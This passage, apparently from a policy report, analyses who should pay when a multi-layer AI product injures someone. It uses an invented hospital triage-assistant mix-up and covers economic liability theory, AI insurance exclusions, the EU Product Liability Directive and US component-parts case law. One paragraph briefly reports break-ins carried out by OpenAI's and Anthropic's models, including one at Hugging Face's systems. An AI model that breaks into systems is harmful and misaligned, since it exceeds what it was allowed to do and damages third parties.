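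If a court made the software firm pay for all the losses, the hospitals would have no financial reason to scan. Fixed shares can fail too. If the hospitals always paid 10% of the losses, scanning would cost them $100,000 and save them only $70,000. They would skip it, even though it would reduce total losses by $700,000. Schäfer and Schönenberger describe this as a general problem when several injurers act independently and each pays a fixed fraction of the losses.

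A negligence rule can solve this problem by setting a standard of care for each party. If the firm has separated the notes, a hospital that fails to scan pays the whole loss, so hospitals scan. But courts need to know what each precaution costs and how well it works in combination with the others. The rule also leaves patients with the remaining $100,000 of expected harm when everyone has been careful. The firm therefore ignores that harm when deciding how many hospitals to sell to, as Shavell explains, whereas strict liability would make it part of the price.

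Joint responsibility may be most useful when the parties keep influencing the system after release. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) recommends joint liability for developer and deployer when data from users feeds back into a model, because an attacker could insert biased data and both companies can build safeguards against it. When a deployer adapts an open model for a specific purpose, the paper would hold the deployer liable first. That fits the triage case if the adaptation caused the fault, but not if the open model already had a hidden fault.

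*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a party that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention. In its example, which is close to the triage accident, the person who approves the last step may be liable, while the designer of the memory that caused the error is not. The warning is sound for a firm that sells memory software, but weaker for researchers who earn nothing from their method. They could avoid liability by not publishing, which would remove the risk but also deprive society of the method.

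### Why contracts do not solve the problem

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were free, people would take the same precautions whoever the law made pay for the harm. Suppose the law makes the 20 hospitals pay for every mix-up. Separating the notes would save them $900,000 a year, so they could offer the software firm $200,000 to do it. The firm would spend $150,000 and keep the other $50,000. If the law made the firm pay instead, it would separate the notes to avoid paying for mix-ups. Patients would be equally safe in both cases, but the hospitals and the firm would pay different amounts.

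Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free, and in the triage case most of the necessary bargains would never happen. The man with the head injury cannot negotiate over the assistant's memory before the ambulance arrives. The hospital and the software firm can agree which of them will bear the cost of his claim, but that agreement does not compensate him. European product liability law also does not let a manufacturer contract out of its liability to him.

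The hospitals do have a contract with the firm, but they may not know enough to use it. Shavell shows that if customers can see how dangerous each company's product is, a careful company can charge more, so it has reason to take care even without the threat of liability. If customers know only the average danger, no company can charge extra for its own care, so without liability none takes any. Nobody had tested the triage assistant with a shared store, so a hospital could not have told it apart from a safer one.

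The researchers have no contract with any of the hospitals. A hospital that wanted to pay them for a test would first have to find out that the assistant used their method. If one hospital paid for the test, the other 19 would benefit without paying, so each would prefer to wait for another to pay.

A small firm may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes, which weakens its reason to prevent it. In the example with 20 hospitals, the chance of at least one mix-up in a year is

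1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If separating the notes cuts each hospital's risk to 0.5%, the chance falls to about 10%. A firm with only $200,000 to lose would reduce its expected loss by about $109,000, which is less than the $150,000 cost of separating them. If it cared only about money, it would leave the notes mixed and risk bankruptcy.

Large suppliers, by contrast, can usually offer standard terms and refuse to change them. Business software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to roughly one year's fees. If the triage firm pays the model developer $50,000 a year, such a limit would leave the firm to cover at least 95% of a $1 million claim, even if the model caused the accident.

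### Indemnities and insurance exclusions

Some contracts do shift losses back to model developers through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal losses. Since 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered many business customers indemnities against copyright claims over what their models produce. This makes economic sense because the developer chooses the training data and its customers cannot inspect it. But these indemnities are limited to intellectual property, so they would not cover an injured patient's claim against the triage firm. The customer generally bears the risk of how it uses the model.

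Insurance could cover that gap, but insurers are becoming more cautious. Companies have often had "silent cover", where an ordinary policy might pay for an AI accident because it didn't exclude one. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now replacing this with explicit cover or, more commonly, exclusions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

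Carrier Management (2026) describes three of these forms. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" from general liability policies, and another removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury. The third could affect the triage firm most directly, because it removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers products and completed work. Hospitals normally insure against malpractice separately, so these forms don't necessarily affect their malpractice cover.

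Other insurance policies might still protect the firm. Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber policies and policies for errors in technology services may cover some AI losses. But Lathrop GPM, another law firm, reports that some insurers have introduced absolute exclusions, which remove cover for any loss involving AI use or development. The insurer Berkley introduced one in 2025 for several kinds of policy, including those for professional errors.

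In July 2026, nobody knew how many insurers would adopt the standard exclusions. A lawyer told Carrier Management that some might prefer to cover AI for a higher premium, particularly if customers resisted the exclusions. The same article cites a study that found AI-related lawsuits more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Most of those suits did not concern physical injuries, so insurers have little experience pricing accidents like the one in the triage case. The exclusions are better evidence of insurers' uncertainty about pricing than of how dangerous AI products are.

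Insurance does not have to make companies careless. Shavell explains that an insurer that can observe precautions can charge careful customers less. A large enough discount for separating patients' notes would give the triage firm a reason to separate them, even if it had few assets of its own. An exclusion removes that discount. A wealthy developer without cover has a strong reason to be careful because it must pay for accidents itself, but a firm with $200,000 can still lose only $200,000, and the patient can no longer claim the insurer's money.

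### When a weak safety rule makes products less safe

Legislators might respond by setting a minimum standard for the companies closest to the user. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how this could reduce safety.

The model has a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist that adapts it, as the triage firm does. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share future revenue. Next, the developer chooses how much to invest in safety, and the specialist decides how much to add. If either company withdraws, neither earns anything.

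In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and the cost of improving safety rises with the square of the improvement. Let s₀ be the level the developer reaches and s₁ the final level. If the companies split the revenue equally, their profits are

developer: ½s₁ − s₀²

specialist: ½s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 and the final safety level is 0.5. Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist to reach at least 0.4. The developer can now invest nothing, because the specialist must reach 0.4 anyway. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, but the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The formulas give these results for four possible rules.

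| Minimum standard | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version, if both companies receive part of the revenue, there is always some weak standard that backfires when applied to the specialist alone. A standard at or above the level the companies would reach without regulation cannot backfire. They also prove that well-chosen standards for both companies can raise safety and both profits. The companies could not achieve this through promises alone, because the specialist would do better by cutting back once the developer had invested. Laufer and colleagues also found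 both effects in simulations where the companies invested in performance as well as safety.

This is a good reason to avoid weak rules for specialists alone, but little reason to leave them unregulated. In the table, a strict standard for the specialist alone produces as much safety as standards for both companies. But under that standard the developer takes all the profit, and any further cost would drive the specialist out of the market.

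The result also depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Safety earns money in the model, so the developer invests in it voluntarily, and a weak rule gives the developer a reason to stop. If customers cannot see how safe a product is, the developer may have little investment for a weak rule to discourage. The model also treats safety as one quantity that either company can increase. That might suit general reliability, but a developer cannot scan wristbands and a hospital's software supplier cannot retrain a closed AI model. The model also assumes that companies always comply, and it leaves out injured people and lawsuits.

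The formulas also leave out component researchers. If these researchers took the developer's place in the formulas but received no share of the revenue, they would invest nothing in safety, whether or not a rule applied to the companies that use their work. The rule therefore could not reduce their investment.

### Pooled compensation when nobody can divide the blame

Sometimes a court cannot tell whose mistake caused an accident. Shavell describes the traditional rule, under which a defendant pays only if it is more than 50% likely to have caused the harm. Suppose investigators know that a single mistake mixed up the patients' notes, and they put the chance that the researchers made it at 10%, the model developer at 20%, the software firm at 45% and the hospital at 25%. None of them passes 50%, so the patient receives nothing. Under proportional liability, which courts have sometimes used,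 the four would pay $100,000, $200,000, $450,000 and $250,000 of a $1 million loss.

One of the liability models Hilbert suggests for AI products with many makers is the American Superfund law on polluted land. He describes it as making each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. The law can be harsher than that, because a court may make one polluter pay for everything unless that polluter proves the harm can reasonably be divided. Either version would give companies a reason to keep good records, but would be a bad rule for volunteers and university researchers, who might have to disprove their part in accidents involving products they had never seen.

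Hilbert's other models collect the money in advance. The United States taxes every dose of certain vaccines to finance a compensation fund, and a presumption of causation helps injured people claim from it. About 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements, with no official ruling that a vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators contribute to a common insurance pool. Hilbert presents such schemes as an addition to liability for fault.

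A compensation fund financed by a flat levy does little to prevent harm. If every triage firm pays the same amount per hospital, a firm that keeps patients' notes separate pays as much as one that doesn't. The fund could charge careful firms less, or pay the victim and then recover the money from a firm that was clearly at fault. A levy on sales would also exempt researchers who give their methods away, without requiring a court to decide whether they contributed to the harm.

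Under Colorado's rule for discrimination suits, each company's share of liability depends on its relative fault (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026). This rewards care better than a common fund does, but it requires evidence about each company's conduct, which is missing when nobody can trace the cause of the harm.

### The missing cost data

The figures in the triage example are invented because there seems to be no public record of what AI precautions cost at each layer and how much harm they prevent. Hilbert points out that no system yet tracks AI harms, so any count of them is a minimum. We would also need to know how often each system is used, since a thousand mix-ups in ten thousand consultations is a much higher rate than a thousand in ten million.

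Serious injuries are also too rare to be a good measure. In the example, 20 hospitals with no precautions would have a 36% chance of getting through a year without a serious injury. A better measure would be how often an assistant retrieves the wrong patient's notes, whether or not anyone is hurt. Software could log most of these errors by comparing the patient number on each note with the number on the open record, if both had one and staff reported when they had opened the wrong record.

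A health service could randomly assign hospitals to use separate notes, wristband scanning, both or neither, and record the errors, staff time and software costs. The results would show whether the software firm can prevent most of the errors alone or the hospitals have to act as well. For model developers, the relevant figures are the cost of testing and the number of customers who change their products after a warning. Insurers could offer lower premiums in return for some of this information.

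The effort needed to prevent harm would be easiest to measure for researchers. A conference could ask everyone who submits a paper on a memory module how many hours they spent testing the module for leaks between users, and whether they changed anything as a result.

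## When the maker of a part is liable in European law

Under European product liability law, whoever made a defective product must compensate the people it injures, however careful the maker was, so a court does not have to work out who could have prevented the accident most cheaply. The 1985 rules left unclear whether this applied to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, makes clear that it does and sets out when the maker of a part must pay as well. The directive deals only with compensation, whereas Article 25 of the AI Act covers what suppliers must share before anything goes wrong.

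The directive covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to products sold before then. The original text had December 9, but a one-line correction changed the date in May (the Official Journal of the European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026).

### Products, components and control

Article 4(1) lists software as a product. Software counts whether it runs on the customer's computer or on a server reached over the internet, so a company that sells online access to a model can be a manufacturer.

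A component is any item, tangible or not, that is part of a product or connected to it (Article 4(4)). This includes "related services", which are digital services that a product needs for at least one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system.

Liability depends heavily on the manufacturer's control, a term defined in Article 4(5). Manufacturers control the parts they add themselves and the parts that others add with their consent. They also keep control of a product as long as they can supply updates to it. Recommending a brand of add-on, or making it technically possible to connect one, does not count as consent.

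Control matters because a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale (Article 11(1)(c)). Under Article 11(2), that defence is unavailable if the defect came from software, an update, a missing safety update or a related service within the manufacturer's control. A company whose AI system becomes dangerous by learning from its users therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that the system was safe when it was sold.

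### When the maker of the part pays too

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires (Article 7). Courts consider foreseeable uses of the product, its ability to keep learning, and the effect of other products that people will probably connect to it. A long list of warnings does not make a defective product safe.

Article 8(1) makes the manufacturer of the finished product liable for defects in any component that entered the product under its control. The component's maker is also liable if a defect in the component made the whole product defective. Article 12(1) then makes the two companies jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the full amount from either. If a patient loses €1 million and the product's manufacturer has only €200,000, the patient can collect the other €800,000 from the component's maker. Article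 14 lets a company that has paid try to recover money from the others under national law.

The maker of a component has its own defence under Article 11(1)(f). It is not liable if it proves that the product's defect came from the product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. For example, a company might supply a speech recogniser for quiet offices, which an ambulance manufacturer then installs beside the siren. If the recogniser works as specified and the defect comes from where it was installed, only the ambulance manufacturer is liable. The supplier needs good records to prove this, so it has a reason to record what it tested and what it told its customer.

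Any defendant can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was within the manufacturer's control (Article 11(1)(e)). The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company cannot defend itself by saying it had not read the literature. This gives researchers' warnings some legal force. Once a paper reports that a memory method mixes up users, any company that later sells a product with that method will struggle to argue that the defect was undiscoverable. Article 18 allows countries to remove this defence for particular types of product.

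Article 12(2) gives small software suppliers some protection. A manufacturer can agree by contract not to recover money from the supplier of a defective software component if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. In EU law, that generally means fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. But the victim can still sue the small supplier for the full damages, so the agreement does little to protect the supplier if the manufacturer goes bankrupt.

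Article 15 forbids companies from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to the injured person. If a model developer's standard terms cap its liability at one year's fees, the cap may still affect how the companies divide the compensation between them, but it cannot reduce what the injured person receives.

### Disclosure and presumptions of defect

The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This could be nearly impossible for a patient who has never seen the software, so Articles 9 and 10 make it easier. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned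 in ordinary use.

Article 10(4) further eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link with the damage, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and adds that claimants need not explain how an AI system works internally. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

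These rules help with the problem of many hands, because a person who sues the final manufacturer does not need to find out which layer failed. Suing a component's maker takes more knowledge, since that claim requires a defect in the component itself. The directive also leaves disclosure by outsiders to national law, so it does not help a patient obtain test results from researchers who are not defendants.

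### Why a published method escapes

These rules do not cover a method that exists only as a paper. Recital 13, in the preamble, says that information is not a product, and gives e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. The preamble does not explain why it treats source code differently from software. It notes that software can cause damage when it runs, so the reason may be that source code does nothing until somebody runs it.

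The Court of Justice of the European Union had made a similar distinction under the 1985 rules. Its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) concerned an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher.

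The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The advice was a service and the newspaper only its medium, so the mistake was not a characteristic of the newspaper itself. Strict liability therefore did not apply to the publisher, the printer or the article's author. The Court left open claims on other grounds, such as carelessness. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a commentary in the *European Review of Private Law*, accepts the result but not all of the Court's arguments.

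The case for exempting a researcher's paper is stronger than the case for exempting the column. The reader followed the column's advice when she put horseradish on her skin, whereas a memory paper can affect a patient only after several companies have built, tested and sold something, and those companies can check the formula.

Companies that sell AI products will find *Krone* less useful. The European Law Institute, a non-profit organisation whose earlier proposals influenced the directive, adapts the horseradish case to social media in *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026). If a platform merely displays a user's post that gives the wrong time, the post is still only information. If the platform's AI writes the faulty recipe, or picks the one wrong recipe out of many correct ones because of faulty training, the platform's own functions caused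 the injury and strict liability can apply. On this reasoning, the triage firm could not defend itself by saying that the assistant had merely displayed an accurate medication list, because the assistant had chosen the wrong patient's list.

Researchers usually publish code as well. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which the European Parliament and Council say is meant to avoid hampering innovation and research. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, but the people who developed it without commercial purpose are not.

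### How the same method becomes a component

The exemption depends on how the method reaches other people, so the same memory method can be inside or outside the directive.

| Form of the memory method | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| A paper with formulas | Information, so not a product |
| Free code from volunteers or a university, outside any business | Excluded |
| The same free code inside a model that a company sells | The company is liable for defects in the code |
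| A package that a firm sells to other companies | A product, and a component once a customer builds it in |
| An online memory service that other products need in order to work | A component of those products |

Suppose the university researchers found a company and sell their method as a ready-made package. The formulas are unchanged, but the company is now the manufacturer of a component and is strictly liable if a defect in that component makes a customer's product unsafe. This fits the benefit test, because the company now earns money from the method, and it also has customers it can warn.

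Giving the package away would not necessarily restore the exemption. The directive still applies if users provide personal data in exchange and the company uses it for anything beyond improving security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a free module that a large AI company releases partly to attract customers to its paid services. According to the preamble, non-profit organisations generally act outside business, but it contains no such assurance for companies.

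An optimizer, even one that a firm sells, is probably not a component of the model, because it is used in training but does not become part of the model, much as a lathe does not become part of the car it helps make. Optimizer software that a firm sells is a product in its own right, but a victim would have to show that a defect in it caused the injury through the model, and existing experiments on optimizers would give that claim little support.

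### Harms that count

Article 6 covers three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work

Victims can recover all the financial losses that follow from such damage, for instance lost wages after an injury. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Only natural persons, not companies, can claim.

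The directive does not cover money lost without any of this damage, such as savings that an AI agent transfers to the wrong account or that faulty investment software loses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear the resulting losses. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability under the directive either, though other laws may provide compensation.

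This is a large gap for AI, which often harms people through a refused loan, a lost job or a leaked record. But the restriction keeps liability within limits that a manufacturer can insure. A single faulty model could cause small financial losses to millions of people, and without the restriction, joint and several liability would expose every component maker to the total.

### The triage case, party by party

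Assume that the triage assistant goes on sale in January 2027 in a country that has adopted the new rules.

The software firm has the weakest position. It sells the assistant under its own name, so it is the manufacturer. The European Law Institute discusses a similar example, a hospital's cancer-detection system, and treats the AI as a product when considering its provider's liability. The public is surely entitled to expect that a triage assistant will not use another patient's medication list, and a court might well call this an obvious malfunction. The firm could not rely on the state-of-knowledge defence merely because nobody had tested the shared store, since a simple test with two similar patients would have revealed the fault.

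The firm would probably blame the nurse, who accepted the suggestion. Under Article 13(1), a third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. However, national law decides whether a human decision breaks the causal link between a defect and an injury. The institute cites guiding principles that treat people's foreseeable reactions to software, including too much trust in it, as part of how the software operates. That seems right for a product whose purpose is to influence nurses' decisions.

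The model developer is also liable if its model, including the memory, was itself defective. Since related services count as components, the patient would not have to argue over whether online access to a model is software or a service. The developer's best defence is that the firm designed the assistant to keep all the patients' notes in one store. This could succeed if the developer supplied the memory for one user at a time and made that clear. The defence is much weaker if the developer sold the memory for general business use, where colleagues often share records, and never mentioned the limits of the tests.

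The volunteers who maintain the library are exempt under Article 2(2). The developer cannot shift liability to them, because it became responsible for their code by building it into a commercial product.

The university researchers published information and are not manufacturers. The patient could still sue them for negligence under national law, as *Krone* allows, but the claim would probably fail because their paper described the tests accurately and several companies made their own decisions afterwards.

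The hospital provides a service, so the patient would normally have to sue it under national malpractice law. In an earlier case that the institute cites, a hospital had no product liability for a defective heated mattress made by another company. The hospital could become a manufacturer if it had built the assistant itself, and might become one if it merged separate accounts into one store. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. But if the firm had offered shared accounts as a setting, it would arguably have consented to the change and would remain liable.

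The patient's simplest course is to sue the software firm for his medical costs, care and lost income, and to also sue the developer if the firm cannot pay. He has three years from the time he knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. The other patient, whose medication list the assistant exposed, has no claim under the directive, but data protection law covers the exposure.

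### National laws

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries will be late. In September, Baird (2026) counted three countries that had finished and twelve that had drafts. The three are Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament held the first reading of its bill on March 4, and the law is planned to take effect on December 9 (A&O Shearman's *Germany*, 2026). The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the German states, had singled out component makers when it commented on the bill's costs for manufacturers. France and Spain had not begun legislating by the end of 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes delays there as realistic.

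The delays matter because a directive generally cannot create obligations between private parties by itself. In a country without a new law, the triage patient would have to sue under the old one. Judges must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, but the patient might still have to argue that software is a product.

Article 3 forbids member states to set stricter or more lenient rules than the directive's, except where the directive gives them a choice. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, since updated) lists compensation for non-material harm as one area where they differ, and Germany's draft allows such compensation. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* notes that Hungary has kept the state-of-knowledge defence but limited it for medicines.

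### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have harmonised rules on evidence and the burden of proof, making it easier for people to show that someone's carelessness with AI had harmed them. Such claims matter most where strict product liability does not apply, as with purely financial losses or a hospital's own mistakes. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify European law and make the economy more competitive.

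The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models revived the debate over AI liability. On October 22, 2026, the parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue in the European Parliament, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

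Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, some not yet in force, and that Europe needs less regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also said that month that the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The division is not strictly between parties. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), named Axel Voss, a centre-right German member, among those who saw gaps in the law.

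Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation, because the AI Act mainly sets safety duties and fines, which do not compensate people who are injured. Kokalari would have a better case for waiting, since no court has yet ruled under the new product liability rules. Van Sparrentak's phone charger is not the best example for her side, because the new rules already make the seller of a defective AI product pay for physical injuries. Her demand to cover testing is more convincing. As a company, Hugging Face could not claim under the product liability directive for the break-in at its systems, and neither could a small business that lost money in a similar attack.

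## When the supplier of a part is liable in American law

The United States has no national product liability law like the European directive. State courts developed most of the rules case by case, often guided by the Restatements, which are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) sets out the component-parts doctrine, which covers when the supplier of a part is liable for harm caused by the finished product.

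### Two routes to liability

Section 5 applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute components. A supplier is liable in two situations:

- The component was defective in itself, and that defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The maker of an electric motor is liable by the first route if bad wiring inside the motor starts a fire. It is liable by the second if it helped a customer design a blender without air vents and the motor, though not defective itself, overheats as a result.

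In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), a metal press made by Komatsu had crushed a factory worker's hand. The press had a light curtain, a safety device that stops the machine when something breaks a beam. But another company had designed the production line to the factory owner's specifications, and its layout put a robot in the path of the beam, so the line could run only with the curtain switched off. A federal appeals court asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether the state's law included the component-parts doctrine. The Tennessee court adopted section 5 and found that every court to consider the question had accepted the doctrine.

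Under the official comments on section 5, a supplier can participate substantially by designing a part specifically for the product, helping change the product to accept the part, or playing a large role in choosing which part to use. Building a part to the customer's specifications does not count, and giving technical advice about the part is not enough by itself.

Courts give mainly practical reasons for the doctrine. Without it, a supplier would have to hire experts in every customer's line of business and second-guess companies that know their own products better. The cost would raise prices and discourage innovation. If a cheap part has thousands of uses, investigating each one and writing a warning for it could cost more than the part earns.

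These reasons depend on the maker of the finished product being able to examine the part. It can examine a valve, or an optimizer whose formula anyone can read, but it is much less able to examine a closed AI model, whose training data and test results it may never see. The case for protecting component researchers under the doctrine is therefore stronger than the case for protecting model developers.

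### Asbestos on warships

A supplier can foresee harm and still not be liable for it. Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of an American aircraft carrier from 1965 to 1967 and breathed in asbestos dust. Nearly 40 years later he developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, and died. His family sued Crane and Warren, which had supplied valves and pumps for the ship at least 20 years before he served on it. Some of this equipment originally contained asbestos seals, but the Navy had long since replaced them with seals from other companies. The Navy had also covered the equipment with other companies' asbestos insulation. The family argued that Crane and Warren could have foreseen that the Navy would use these seals and insulation.

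In *O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012), the California Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the manufacturers, holding that a company is liable for harm from someone else's product only if its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination. As an example of the first exception, the court cited power tools that could be used only to grind metal, which released toxic dust from the metal and from discs made by other companies. For the second, it cited a bin custom-built for a factory, where workers cleaning the bin had to reach close to an exposed rotating shaft.

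The judges reasoned that Crane and Warren had no influence over the safety of other companies' seals and earned nothing from selling them. They also feared that if each manufacturer had to warn about every product that customers might use with its own, users would get so many warnings that none would help.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) set a different rule for maritime cases, by six votes to three. Several companies had delivered equipment to the Navy in "bare-metal" condition, and the Navy had added the asbestos later. The Court held that a manufacturer must warn users if three conditions hold:

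- Its product requires the added part in order to work as intended.
- The manufacturer knows, or has reason to know, that the combination is likely to be dangerous.
- It has no reason to think that users will realise the danger.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The California court found no evidence that Crane's and Warren's equipment needed asbestos to work, and it expressly left open whether a manufacturer would be liable if its product required a defective part. Both courts refused to base liability on foreseeability alone.

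*DeVries* also contains an economic argument that favours component makers. Citing Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents*, the justices reasoned that the maker of the whole product is often better placed to warn, because a parts maker may know only that its part "could conceivably be used in any number of ways". They left open the possibility that a parts maker must sometimes warn too. Outside maritime law, according to Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn*, section 5 generally requires suppliers to warn only about the part's own risks.

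A company that sells an AI assistant without the memory it needs to be useful resembles the manufacturers in *DeVries*. The inventor of the memory method is closer to the parts maker, who doesn't know where the part will end up.

### What happened when patients sued the suppliers of implant materials

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break up inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had far more money. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits. It won every one that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from selling material for these implants.

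DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same after patients with silicone breast implants began suing silicone suppliers. In a survey for an industry association, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. The association wanted legal protection for suppliers, so its survey is weaker evidence than the three companies' withdrawals.

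Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing American patents for implants with those for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. The comparison excluded jaw and breast implants, so the fall was not simply a reaction to the failure of those products. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had better access to other suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials was an important cause, though patients' fears might also have reduced demand for implants of every kind.

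Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. Congress found that suppliers "have very rarely been held liable" but had stopped selling some materials, partly because of the cost of litigation. Under the Act, the supplier of a material or part for an implant is liable only if it also made or sold the implant, or if what it supplied did not meet the contract or agreed specifications. The supplier can ask a court to dismiss the case before most of the expensive exchange of evidence begins. The Act does not protect suppliers against claims over the silicone in breast implants. Galasso and Luo found that implant patenting recovered gradually, starting four to five years after the Act, but they did not try to estimate precisely how much of the recovery the Act caused.

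This is fairly strong evidence that lawsuits can drive suppliers away even when the suppliers win. It doesn't show that the lawsuits did more harm than good. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they did not weigh this against the benefit of fewer failed implants. They also note that the two earlier large studies of the question found that more liability was, on average, associated with more research or patenting. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) found that lawsuits against medical device companies reduced the number of new products in the affected categories but did not slow the companies' patenting.

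The implant evidence carries over to AI best for companies that sell general components. A company that earns little from hospitals could stop selling to them and keep its other customers, as DuPont did. DuPont's patenting of polymers did not noticeably fall, because its inventions still earned money in other markets. But university researchers have no sales in other markets to make up for the risk, and they cannot easily keep hospital suppliers from using a method once it is published. A single $61,000 lawsuit could deter them from publishing at all, so a quick way to get a case dismissed would matter as much as a rule under which they eventually win.

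### Mushrooms and aeronautical charts

American law also distinguishes products from ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the American publisher. It held that strict liability covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The judges worried that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas and theories. The European court reached much the same result in the horseradish case thirty years later.

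The judges in *Winter* distinguished the mushroom book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products. They compared a chart to a compass, because both are technical tools that people use directly, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product.

In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), one of the chart cases, an appeals court upheld the chart maker Jeppesen's liability for an aircraft crash in Alaska. Jeppesen had turned a government landing procedure into a chart, and it was liable even though the flaw was in the government's procedure. By analogy, a company that turns a published formula into a working memory module could be strictly liable for a flaw in the formula, while the researchers who published it would not be.

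Free code is harder to classify. It resembles a chart more than a book, because a computer can run it without anyone reading it. But volunteers and university researchers who give code away are not normally in the business of distributing products, so section 5 does not cover them. A company that gives away a module to promote its paid services might be covered, because the Restatement treats promotional giveaways as commercial distribution.

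### Google and the Character.AI case

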